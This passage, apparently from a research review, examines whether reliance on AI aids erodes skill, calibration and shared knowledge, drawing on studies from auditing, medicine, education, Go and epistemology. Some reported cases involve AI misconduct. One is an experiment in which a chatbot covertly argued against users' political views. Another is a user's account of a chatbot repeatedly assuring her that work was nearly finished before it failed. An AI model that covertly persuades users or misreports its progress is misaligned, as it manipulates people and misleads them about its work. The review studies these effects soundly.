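Snellman feared that weather forecasters who relied on statistical guidance would lose their own insight into the atmosphere, but his figures came from forecasters who still had the guidance. Testing people without their aid is a more direct way to look for such a loss. Arnold, Collier and colleagues (*Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?*, 2018) use "deskilling" to cover both professionals who forget skills they no longer practise and newcomers who never learn the skills because the technology does the work. An experienced accountant who uses an AI assistant might forget tax rules, and a beginner might never learn them.

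### Auditors without their software

Large accounting firms give their auditors software that enforces the firm's way of carrying out an audit. Some systems leave most judgments to the auditor, while others guide the auditor closely. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, asked auditors from three major international firms to list, without their usual software, the main business risks for clients in an industry they knew. Auditors whose systems normally gave little support listed more of the relevant risks than those whose systems guided them closely. The auditors had about six years of experience on average, so the difference could reflect long use of the software.

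A difference in recruitment or training could also explain the result, since there were only three firms. Arnold and colleagues describe a similar comparison of two firms by Stuart and Prawitt (2012). Auditors from the firm with the more formalised process did as well as the others on two simple tasks, but significantly worse on two complex ones. A lack of practice in making judgments would explain this pattern, though the simple tasks may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

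An experiment by McCall and colleagues (2008) supports the idea that novices learn less when a system helps them. Novices who used a knowledge management system did better on a learning task than those who worked by hand, but did significantly worse once they lost the system.

These three studies measured knowledge and performance, not confidence or calibration. They compared more guidance with less or none, and did not test the effect of telling users how likely an aid is to be wrong.

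Arnold and colleagues also tested whether a different design would teach novices more. Over three days of training, 67 novice accountants worked through six reconstructed client cases with a system's help. Their knowledge became more like experts' knowledge if the system arranged its screens the way experts organise the subject, or if it showed explanations automatically instead of on request. No group worked without a system, so the experiment can't show whether the better designs fully prevented deskilling.

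### Doctors and a computer that gave probabilities

A diagnostic computer developed in Leeds in the early 1970s was closer to a hedging assistant. The commentary *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* explains that it estimated the probabilities of seven common causes of abdominal pain. It used Bayes' rule to combine how common each disease was with how often patients who had it showed particular symptoms. *Computer-aided Diagnosis of Acute Abdominal Pain* (de Dombal, Leaper and colleagues, 1972) reported that the computer was right 91.8% of the time in its first trial, with 304 patients.

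Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, then studied the system in eight British hospitals, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the hospitals introduced the system and 65.3% afterwards. The researchers counted a missing diagnosis as an error, so part of the improvement came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often. The share of patients without a diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%.

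The doctors also had to fill in a structured form about each patient's symptoms. In four of the hospitals, the researchers divided 112 doctors into groups to separate the effects of the form, the computer and feedback on each doctor's performance. Accuracy was 45.7% at the start, 56.7% with the form alone and 64.8% with the form and the computer, so more than half of the 19-point gain came without the computer's probabilities.

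Adams and colleagues wrote that the doctors did not seem to have lost their own ability to decide, but their study did not test this by removing the system. An earlier study came closer to measuring unaided judgment. Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) had doctors in Leeds diagnose 1,196 patients before the computer did, and regularly told them how both had performed. The doctors' accuracy on patients with surgical disorders rose from 40% during the study. Because they made their diagnoses first, they could not have been copying the computer's answer for that patient. But they too used a structured form, and they received feedback on their own results as well as the computer's.

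In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), a critical review of this research, Sutton credits much of the benefit to the forms and some to the feedback, and advises researchers to concentrate on those instead of the computer. Sutton's *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989) gives another reason to doubt that doctors learned from the probabilities. In 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals, clinicians were right 65% of the time, compared with 48% to 59% for the program and 56% to 62% for an amended version, so doctors would have had little to gain from imitating the program.

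The abdominal pain studies found no sign that an aid that gave probabilities harmed doctors' judgment, and only weak evidence that the probabilities improved it. The studies measured whether diagnoses were right, not how sure the doctors were.

### Colonoscopy after three months with AI

A more recent study did find that doctors' unaided performance fell. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI that marks suspicious spots on the video. The date of each examination determined whether they used it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

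Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. If nothing had changed, a difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The fall in detection may have had causes other than the AI, however. The two periods involved different patients, and the later group may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors' workload may also have changed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so it can't separate the AI's effect from these other possible causes. Introducing the AI at hospitals at randomly chosen times would provide a stronger test, because results from the hospitals still waiting for it would show whether detection was falling anyway.

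The AI either marked a spot or didn't, so it showed no degrees of uncertainty for doctors to learn from. The study measured detection, which depends on attention as well as skill, and did not measure confidence.

### Fifteen minutes of help with fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* calls earlier evidence of deskilling, including the colonoscopy study, largely correlational. Its own three experiments randomly assigned a total of 1,222 people to work with or without help.

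In the first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems, from 5/6 − 1/3 up to problems with three steps. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every problem and solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning, and both groups did three more problems without it. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions instead of fractions. The table shows how people did on the last three problems.

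| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% (could be chance) |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably inflated. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with weak arithmetic could meet that threshold by asking the AI. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it. In the second experiment, the researchers based exclusions on a short test that everyone took before the AI appeared. Exclusion rates were then similar in both groups, and the gap shrank to 6 points. The group without AI also had a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, which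 disappeared when the AI did, so the sudden change of screen can't explain the remaining gap.

The number of skipped problems measures persistence, or how willing people are to keep trying. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so skipping saved only effort. People with a grade or a salary at stake might try harder, so the skip rates may not apply in schools or workplaces.

How well people did alone seemed to depend on what they had asked the AI for. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mostly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems alone. People who had mostly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The 12% who reported not using the AI solved 89%.

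The solve rate was 89% among people who ignored the AI and 77% in the group without one. Ignoring an AI is very unlikely to have made people better at fractions, so those who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated from the start. The groups had scored about equally on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems and may have missed such differences. The same self-selection could explain part of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

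The researchers suggest two reasons why people gave up sooner. Once people are used to getting an answer in seconds, working alone may feel slower and harder than before. People who never struggle with a problem may also not find out what they are capable of. If the second explanation is right, AI help should also make people worse at judging their own ability, but the experiments recorded no confidence ratings to test this.

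### How much reasoning the user keeps

Three other studies looked more closely at how people use help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026), 124 people solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five logical rules. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. In the middle phase, one group had no AI, while the other two could click for AI help, which always correctly revealed the position of one object. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each click deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

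On average, all three groups improved with practice. The number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. Help seems to have slowed learning without reducing the ability people already had. Even this is uncertain, since a difference at least as large as the one between cheap help and no AI would arise by chance about one time in ten if help had no effect.

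Wu and colleagues then looked at each person's "solo share", the part of the time spent on a puzzle before the first request for help. Someone who works for 90 seconds, asks for help and finishes 30 seconds later has a solo share of 75%. In their statistical model, how much a person's skill changes depends on where the person started and on this share:

change in skill = a + b × initial skill + c × solo share + individual variation

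People who reasoned longer before asking tended to improve more (best estimate of c 0.125, plausible range 0.002 to 0.246), though the range barely excludes no effect. When the researchers tested the number of requests instead, they found no link with improvement. So someone who thinks hard and then asks three times may learn more than someone who asks once, straight away.

People's performance with help was also a misleading guide to what they could do alone. When Wu and colleagues used performance in the middle phase to predict performance in the final one, their predictions were too high for people who had used AI and too low for those who had not.

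In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) followed 153 students through a university course on mathematical proof. The researchers randomly assigned students to get two AI tools after either the first or second midterm. One was a chatbot that answered questions, and the other commented on proofs, but only after a student had submitted an attempt.

When only half of the students had the AI tools, that half scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the rest. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, the same half scored an estimated 2.47 points lower than the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The plausible range runs from 5.6 points lower to 0.7 points higher, so the tools may have lowered exam scores but are unlikely to have raised them much.

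Once everyone had access, students scored about 3 points lower on the next exam for each additional 100 messages they had sent to the chatbot. Requests for comments on a student's own attempt showed no such link. Students who felt less confident about the course at the start used the chatbot more. Chen and colleagues accounted for this and for earlier grades, but frequent users may still have been struggling in ways the grades didn't capture. The researchers measured confidence only before students had the tools, so the study can't show whether AI use changed it.

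One exchange from the course shows where a hedge might have helped. A student was counting the five-card hands that contain exactly two jacks, and picked three different ranks for the other cards. That method leaves out hands in which the other cards include a pair, so it gives 84,480 hands instead of the correct 103,776. The chatbot, running on GPT-4o, told the student that the method counted too many. A student who believed this would look for extra hands instead of missing ones. Adding "I'm not certain" might have prompted the student to multiply out the numbers, but the chatbot would have had to recognise that its diagnosis was doubtful.

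*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) analysed what people typed. Participants finished a game of Connect Four or Othello with GPT-5.5 as a coach, then played similar positions alone. The researchers gave the coach the best move each time, which it could reveal on request.

In both games, people who more often explained their own thinking to the coach played better afterwards. Among the 111 people who played Othello, those who more often asked what to do played worse. The table gives the correlations between these behaviours and the number of discs a player held at the end.

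| What people typed | With the coach | Alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Their own reasoning | −0.05 (could be chance) | +0.36 |
| Requests for a move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

Asking for moves was associated with better results while the coach was available and worse results after it was removed. A user who judged by the assisted game would conclude that asking was the better habit.

How people phrased a message also affected the help they got. The researchers reworded real messages and sent them to the AI again. It gave more direct answers when the messages directly asked for the next move, and described the board more when they asked about the previous one. This doesn't show that wording changes what people learn. The players who reasoned aloud did no better on the skill measures taken before the coach appeared, but they may have been more inclined to think about the board anyway.

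People who had used a coach played about as well alone as 100 people who had never had one. Their average lead of 0.25 discs per game could be due to chance. Yet they rated their success in those unaided games higher (2.95 compared with 2.51). They had seen how good their moves were in the first game, when the coach was helping, and may have taken some of the credit. This is the only one of the three studies to measure confidence after AI use. Its ratings can't be scored for calibration, but the coached players felt more successful without playing better, so they had probably moved towards overconfidence.

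### What Go players learned from an engine

Professional Go players seem to have benefited from years of studying with software that estimates probabilities. Strong Go engines became freely available after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. For any position, these engines estimate each side's probability of winning and show which moves they rate highest. Professionals study with engines but play tournaments without them, so their tournament games show how well they play unaided.

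*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used an engine to score 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It compared the probability of winning after each human move with the probability after the engine's choice. Players' decisions became significantly better after AI surpassed the best humans. Players also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier recorded games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. This suggests that players had done more than memorise a few recommended openings.

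Some of the improvement probably comes from memory. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, also found better moves after a strong engine's release, especially early in the game, when players can use sequences they prepared at home. An engine scores the moves in both studies, so any move copied from an engine will look good. The whole profession got the engines at about the same time, so there is no group of similar players without them to compare them with. But the players improved after AI arrived, and they had to choose their moves without its help during games.

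The way professionals study may explain why they improved while people in the fraction experiments did worse. A player reviewing a game has already chosen every move without help. If the engine estimated the player's chances at 54% before a move and 47% after it, the player learns that the move lowered those chances by 7 percentage points and can try alternatives. A game often has more than 200 moves, and the player makes about half of them, so two games can give as many scored decisions as the 182 outcomes that the user in the running example sees in a year.

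An assistant's "70% sure" helps users decide how far to trust an answer, while a drop in an engine's probability estimate helps players see which of their own decisions to reconsider. Wu and colleagues cite a chess study by Poulidis and colleagues (2025) in which the effect of AI help depended on whether it told players what to do or only directed their attention.

Professionals also have a strong reason to practise, and they know enough to work out why a move failed. A beginner who played each move the engine suggested would be more like the people who typed "answer?" and might learn as little as they did.

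The Go studies measured the quality of moves, not players' estimates of their chances of winning, so they can't show that years of seeing win probabilities made anyone better calibrated. Even a player who had learned to predict the engine's numbers might misjudge the odds in games between humans, who make mistakes that the engine would not.

### What carries over to an assistant that hedges

The table shows what each study can contribute to the question of hedging.

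| Study | Aid stated its uncertainty | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Audit software (Dowling and colleagues) | Not compared | Knowledge, without the aid |
| Abdominal pain (Adams and colleagues) | Yes, as probabilities | Skill, with the aid |
| Colonoscopy (Budzyń and colleagues) | No | Skill, without the aid |
| Fractions and reading (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence*) | Not varied | Skill and persistence, without the aid |
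| Logic puzzles (Wu and colleagues) | No | Skill, with and without the aid |
| Proof course (Chen and colleagues) | Not varied | Skill, with and without the aid; confidence, before it |
| Board games (Li, Bianchi and colleagues) | Not varied | Skill, with and without the aid; rated success |
| Go (Shin and colleagues) | Yes, as win probabilities | Skill, without the aid |

None of these studies measured calibration, and skill is a poor guide to it. Suppose everyone in the second fraction experiment had felt 77% sure of each answer. The people who never had AI solved 77% of the problems, so their average confidence would have matched their accuracy. Those who lost the AI solved 71%, so they would have been overconfident by 6 points. But if losing the AI had also lowered their confidence by 6 points, they would have been as well calibrated as the people who never had it, despite solving fewer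 problems.

The evidence on people's calibration and confidence after they lose access to an AI comes mainly from the white blood cell and income experiments, which tested people within a single session.

The studies suggest that a hedge affects users' skill mainly if it leads them to do the reasoning themselves. An assistant that solves a problem in full and adds "I'm not certain" has still done the work. A user who then attempts the problem gets practice, while one who asks the assistant to try again gets almost none. No experiment here compared these two responses, so the idea that hedges protect skill when they prompt people to attempt the problem is still a prediction.

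Even then, the practice would be uneven. If the user who reads 730 hedged answers a year worked through 34% of them, the share that people looked up in Kim and colleagues' experiment, that would be about 248 problems, mostly ones that were difficult for the assistant. The user would get no practice on the 2,920 questions the assistant answered without a hedge, though they would have to answer questions like those too if it were unavailable.

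## When a whole society relies on the same sources of doubt

Losing the ability to answer a question without help matters less if a good source is always available. Most people drink tap water and cross bridges that they can't test or inspect themselves. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means holding a belief on someone else's authority without being able to assess the grounds for it. Users of a hedging assistant may also depend on it to decide how sure to be. If millions of people do this with the same few assistants, the effects could reach beyond the individual user.

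### Why relying on others is normal

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that relying on an expert can be more rational than working something out for oneself. Almassi recounts in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007) that Hardwig noticed he believed many things without evidence. Hardwig could imagine gathering the evidence for some of them, but the world is too large, and one person's time and intellect too limited, to do it for them all.

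The user who gets 3,650 answers a year would need about 608 hours, or 76 eight-hour days, to check each one for ten minutes. Even then the user would depend on others, because someone who checks a tax rule on a government website has to trust the website.

Hardwig thought a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, since the layperson can't evaluate the expert's reasons. Critics reply that laypeople can often find indirect evidence. They can check the expert's record, ask other qualified people, consider whether the expert gains from misleading them, and see whether experts who worked separately agree. Some philosophers hold that laypeople should adopt the experts' view wherever clear experts exist. Others think outsourcing nearly every question makes for a poor intellectual life, even if it produces more true beliefs.

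### Whether hedges give users a reason to trust

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper by researchers at Google (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), proposes three conditions that would justify relying on AI in this way. The system should be demonstrably competent, people should be able to find out when it is wrong, and it should behave in intellectually virtuous ways. Admitting uncertainty is a natural example of intellectual virtue.

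Hedges can make an assistant's record more informative. Suppose, as in the earlier example of selective checking, that an assistant is right 90% of the time overall, 97.5% when it doesn't hedge and 60% when it does. A user who knows all three figures has a better reason to accept an unhedged answer than a user who knows only the overall figure. But a user who learns the outcome of about 36 hedged answers a year can't work out these figures without help, especially not for each subject.

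An independent tester could score tens of thousands of answers and publish the results. Users would then depend on the tester, much as patients depend on whoever licenses their doctor. An assistant's hedges therefore give users the most reason to defer to it when someone else has checked those hedges.

Precise hedges are easier to check than vague ones. If only half the claims an assistant rates at 70% are true, a tester can show that the rating is too high. Testers can't do this for "may" or for a standing notice that the system makes mistakes, because both are compatible with almost any record.

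An assistant's hedge is also weak evidence of good faith. A human adviser who admits ignorance may lose a client, so the admission seems honest. An assistant's hedges depend partly on its training, which can discourage even useful hedges.

### When the assistant supplies the belief

Dependence is easier to defend when people still decide for themselves what to believe. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) distinguishes belief delegation from belief offloading. A person who asks an AI to collect arguments about a policy and then makes up their own mind is delegating. They are offloading if they accept a claim mainly because the AI endorsed it, or keep believing it because the AI keeps affirming it.

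Guingrich and colleagues set three conditions for belief offloading. The AI's output must be part of why the person adopts the belief, the person must reason from the belief or act on it, and the belief must keep guiding them over time. In one of their examples, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy groceries, and it suggests Waitrose, an upmarket supermarket. The newcomer keeps shopping there, and other people come to associate them with a "posh" group. If the newcomer had thought about their own values, they might have chosen Aldi, which is cheaper.

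The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens. Its conditions also seem to cover much of what people learn from teachers and newspapers. Guingrich and colleagues answer that an AI generates and frames a claim instead of passing on a belief that someone holds, but teachers frame claims too. The paper's definition requires all three conditions, yet Guingrich and colleagues say that a belief meeting only the first two may already qualify. Two researchers counting cases of belief offloading could therefore reach different totals.

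Users can adopt a hedge on the assistant's authority, even though a hedge like "the evidence is mixed" could keep them in charge by leaving them a decision to make. Someone who repeats the assistant's claim that a treatment "probably works" to friends, but can't say why it might not, has taken both the belief and the doubt from the assistant.

A related worry is that users will lose the ability to judge sources. In *Position*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that people should treat AI as part of their own thinking. They also discuss source monitoring, which is how people keep track of where information came from. They argue that AI may search, filter, summarise and present information in one interface, leaving users fewer chances to assess its credibility.

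Someone who reads five web pages about a medicine may notice that one of them sells it, two cite the same trial and another disagrees. An assistant that answers "it probably helps" replaces those clues with the word "probably". People who rely on such answers may lose skill at judging sources, though so far this has been argued and not measured. An assistant that described the disagreement and linked to the pages would let the reader judge the evidence.

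### A model of shrinking shared knowledge

Society could also lose knowledge even if every user defers to AI sensibly. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) show how this could happen, using a mathematical model with two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone. Context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms, concerns one case.

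The model rests on four main assumptions:

- A good decision needs both kinds of knowledge, and context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge.
- When people work on their own problems, they also add a little to general knowledge, but they get no personal reward for that part.
- AI gives accurate advice about individual cases and adds nothing to general knowledge.
- General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes.

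The second and third assumptions create the problem. Good advice gives people less reason to work on their own cases, so they contribute less to what everyone knows. A programmer who gets a fix from a chatbot has no reason to regret it, but other programmers never see the public write-up the programmer might otherwise have posted.

The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when people's best estimates have less error. If C is the amount that people's effort adds in each period and D is how much the world changes, then:

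next X = 1 / (D + 1/(X + C))

Suppose D is 0.1 and X and C are both 5. The next X is 1/(0.1 + 1/10), which is 5 again, so knowledge is stable. If AI advice cuts C to 0.5, X falls to about 3.5 in the next period, then to 2.9, and eventually settles at 2.

That calculation holds effort constant after the first cut. But in the model, people reduce their effort further as general knowledge declines, because details about their own case become less useful. Whether general knowledge eventually collapses depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its marginal benefit falls by 1%.

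The critical elasticity is 4. When general knowledge is already scarce, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², while the effort people choose is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If X halves, the effort needed falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people halve their effort, which is more than enough for knowledge to recover. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge keeps falling towards zero.

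Above an elasticity of 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses all of it, and if AI advice is accurate enough, every society does. Below 4, general knowledge settles at a positive level, but more accurate advice lowers that level. In both cases, making the advice more accurate beyond some point leaves people worse off in the long run.

Nobody has established whether the elasticity for real people is above or below 4. At exactly 4, a 10% fall in the benefit of effort would reduce effort by about a third. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) say the elasticity is central to the model but unmeasured, and they expect it to vary. Licensing rules and liability keep doctors and lawyers learning, while people without such obligations may stop more readily. Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how public contributions change as firms introduce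 AI at different times. That would show how effort responds to AI, which is not quite the elasticity in the model, so it would not by itself show whether the elasticity is above 4.

The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already false in some fields. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures are available to all biologists. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension of the model. If AI produces a fixed amount of general knowledge in every period, knowledge can no longer fall to zero, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. But if AI's discoveries increase along with the quality of its advice, general knowledge could grow.

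The model doesn't include hedges. Its AI is equally accurate on every question, and users know how accurate it is. If the AI hedged accurately, users would have more reason to work on the hedged questions and less reason to work on the others, so total effort might rise or fall. Few people might then examine the mistakes in its unhedged answers.

Other models show similar risks. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Baumann and colleagues in which people choose between making an effort and using generative AI, which becomes less beneficial as more people use it. In that model, too, people can end up worse off than they were before AI.

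Some evidence suggests that people are contributing less in public. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. This comparison makes ChatGPT a likely cause of the fall, but it doesn't establish that programmers as a whole know less, since they may be doing the same reasoning in private chats or company documents.

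### Why shared errors don't average out

A society can also know less than it should because its members make the same mistakes. When many people estimate something independently, some guess too high and others too low, so the average is usually better than a typical guess. Suppose n people make equally noisy judgments, each with variance s², and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of their average is:

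s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If the errors of 100 people are uncorrelated, the variance of their average error is 0.01 s², where s² is the variance of one person's error. If the correlation between their errors, r, is 0.3, the variance is about 0.31 s², so their average is only about as accurate as that of three independent people. Adding more people barely helps, because the variance can never fall below r × s². If each person is typically wrong by 10 points, the average of 100 people is typically wrong by 1 point when their errors are independent and by about 5.5 points when the correlation is 0.3.

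People who consult the same AI model share its errors. Suppose each person averages their own estimate with the AI's, and the AI's error is the same for everyone and unrelated to their own errors. The table shows the resulting error variances, where 1 is the variance of one person's unaided estimate.

| Source of estimates | One person | Average of 100 people whose own errors are independent | Average of 100 people whose own errors correlate at 0.3 |
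|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| AI as noisy as a person | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| AI with a tenth of a person's error variance | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| AI with a hundredth of a person's error variance | 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.08 |

Using the AI helps each individual in every case, and each user would see only that improvement. If the AI is as noisy as a person, using it halves an individual's error variance but makes the error variance of the average of 100 otherwise independent people about 25 times larger.

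The harm to the group is much smaller if people's errors were correlated from the start, as they probably are among people who read the same newspapers and went to similar schools. In that case, an AI as noisy as a person makes almost no difference to the group's average, and a more accurate AI improves it. These results would be less favourable if the AI had learned its mistakes from the same newspapers.

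The same arithmetic applies to confidence. Suppose the evidence justifies 60% confidence that a food supplement is safe, and people's own estimates are scattered around that figure. If an assistant tells everyone 90% and each person moves halfway toward it, their average confidence rises to 75%, and asking more people won't reveal the error. If they had asked many unrelated advisers, some would have heard 40% and others 80%, and the disagreement would have been a sign that the question was open.

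A layperson who looks for agreement among separate experts could be misled in the same way. Ten friends who think the supplement is safe provide little extra evidence if they all asked the same assistant.

Shared hedges can help too. If an assistant correctly expresses doubt about a claim, thousands of people get the warning at once, and any of them who checks can publish the answer. The risk is greatest for errors that the assistant doesn't hedge, because then none of its users get a warning.

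Real users don't share every error because they use different assistants, word their questions differently, get varying answers and interpret the same hedge differently. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent sign that AI help made people's forecasts less diverse. The correlation of 0.3 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for real users.

The companies that supply the assistants also affect how much error people share. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models AI systems that learn from people's beliefs and feed the results back to them. In the model, systems trained on local or topic-specific data robustly improved learning, and replacing them with a single global system worsened learning on at least one subject. Like the model of knowledge collapse, this is a mathematical result, so its relevance depends on how closely real assistants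 match its assumptions.

### What researchers have measured

Experiments have measured whether conversations with AI change people's opinions and how certain they are, but the ones described here did not compare an assistant that hedges with one that doesn't.

In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income. After seeing the data, the researchers illustrated the effect by treating support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Covert persuasion moved this vote by about 1 percentage point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

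The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, but this explains only part of the difference. Even among people it reached, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings for the topic heard the argument more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. Weekly surveys gave no clear evidence that the effect grew.

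This is mildly reassuring about hedges, which are also brief remarks inside longer answers. But a hedge concerns what the user asked about, so it may have more influence than an aside about basic income. The chatbot argued for basic income with opponents and against it with supporters, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an assistant pushes everyone in the same direction. If everyone shifted 1 point the same way, the shifts would not average out across a population, and Velez and colleagues note that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

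Users partly noticed the chatbot's political slant. They rated it as slightly more biased than the unmodified version and were less willing to keep using it. When Li and colleagues gave people misleading confidence scores, most did not notice the problem, so misplaced certainty may be harder to spot than a political slant.

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues for caution about laboratory results in general. He says that AI systems out-persuade expert humans in studies, but that there is no evidence of such persuasion in the real world. This lack of evidence is evidence against large, obvious effects, but a gradual change of a point or two in what people believe, or in how sure they are, would be easy to miss without a comparison group.

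Two other experiments measured certainty more directly, with different results. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. The researchers told the AI to either strengthen or weaken those beliefs, but found no evidence that it could strengthen them. If this happened across a population, it might make overconfident people better calibrated and people who were already unsure worse calibrated.

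In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk to an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. The assistant generally recommended spending less. Its advice changed how people's expectations about inflation affected their planned and actual spending, but left their uncertainty and their understanding of economics largely unchanged. Many people could therefore act on the same advice without reporting any change in what they believe.

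Longer-term evidence comes mostly from users' own accounts. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore, nearly all of them daily chatbot users. Between April and July 2025, participants recorded their experiences with AI, and researchers interviewed them in their homes and offices for about two hours. Many said AI had made them more capable, for example by helping them think clearly, manage their emotions or deal with doctors.

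For these users, such gains outweighed the chatbots' mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare an investor presentation. It repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it. A medical student who was given a false figure when seeking investment advice said that the chatbot "isn't supposed to be reliable". If people keep using an assistant for how it makes them feel about themselves, how well it hedges may have little effect on which assistant they choose.

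The people with the least predictable lives used chatbots for the widest range of sensitive matters and reported the largest gains. One woman who had lost a parent and grown apart from her friends called her chatbot her "advisor" and "big sister". People in her position may have few other sources to check the assistant against, so they could be more vulnerable to its errors than the average user.

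These accounts show what users value, but not whether they became more capable. Some participants feared they were becoming less capable, including a man who had to stop himself from asking a chatbot to do a simple sum. The study sampled daily users, so it probably missed people who had given up on chatbots after a serious error, and it may understate how much errors matter. Google funded the study and employs several of its authors. Participants seldom felt that their personal gains gave them any influence over government, the job market or AI.

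Researchers could measure shared error directly by randomly assigning a large group of people to use one assistant, a mixture of assistants or none, then asking everyone the same questions and recording how sure they were of their answers. They could estimate r by comparing how often two people in the same group made the same confident mistake. By removing the hedges for some users of each assistant, they could also test whether hedges make such mistakes less common or only make more people doubt the same things.

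## Designs that keep the user judging

A hedge does not require users to think about the answer. Designers can go further by withholding the AI's answer until users have given their own, or by showing users how well they have been judging. Most tests of these designs measured people only while the AI was available, so they can show whether people accepted fewer wrong answers, but not whether they judged better without the AI.

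### Answering before the AI does

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", designs meant to make people form their own view before they accept an AI's. In one design people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, in another they had to wait for it, and in the third they saw it only on request. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a substitute for it. A simulated AI explained each of its suggestions and chose the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

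| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people using them still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people with no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did about 5 percentage points worse when the AI was right. The three designs did not differ reliably from one another. People found them more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but did not trust or like them reliably less.

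People who enjoy demanding thinking, a trait called need for cognition, benefited more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got both the ingredient and the substitute right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence, particularly among people low in this trait. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that people often find the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

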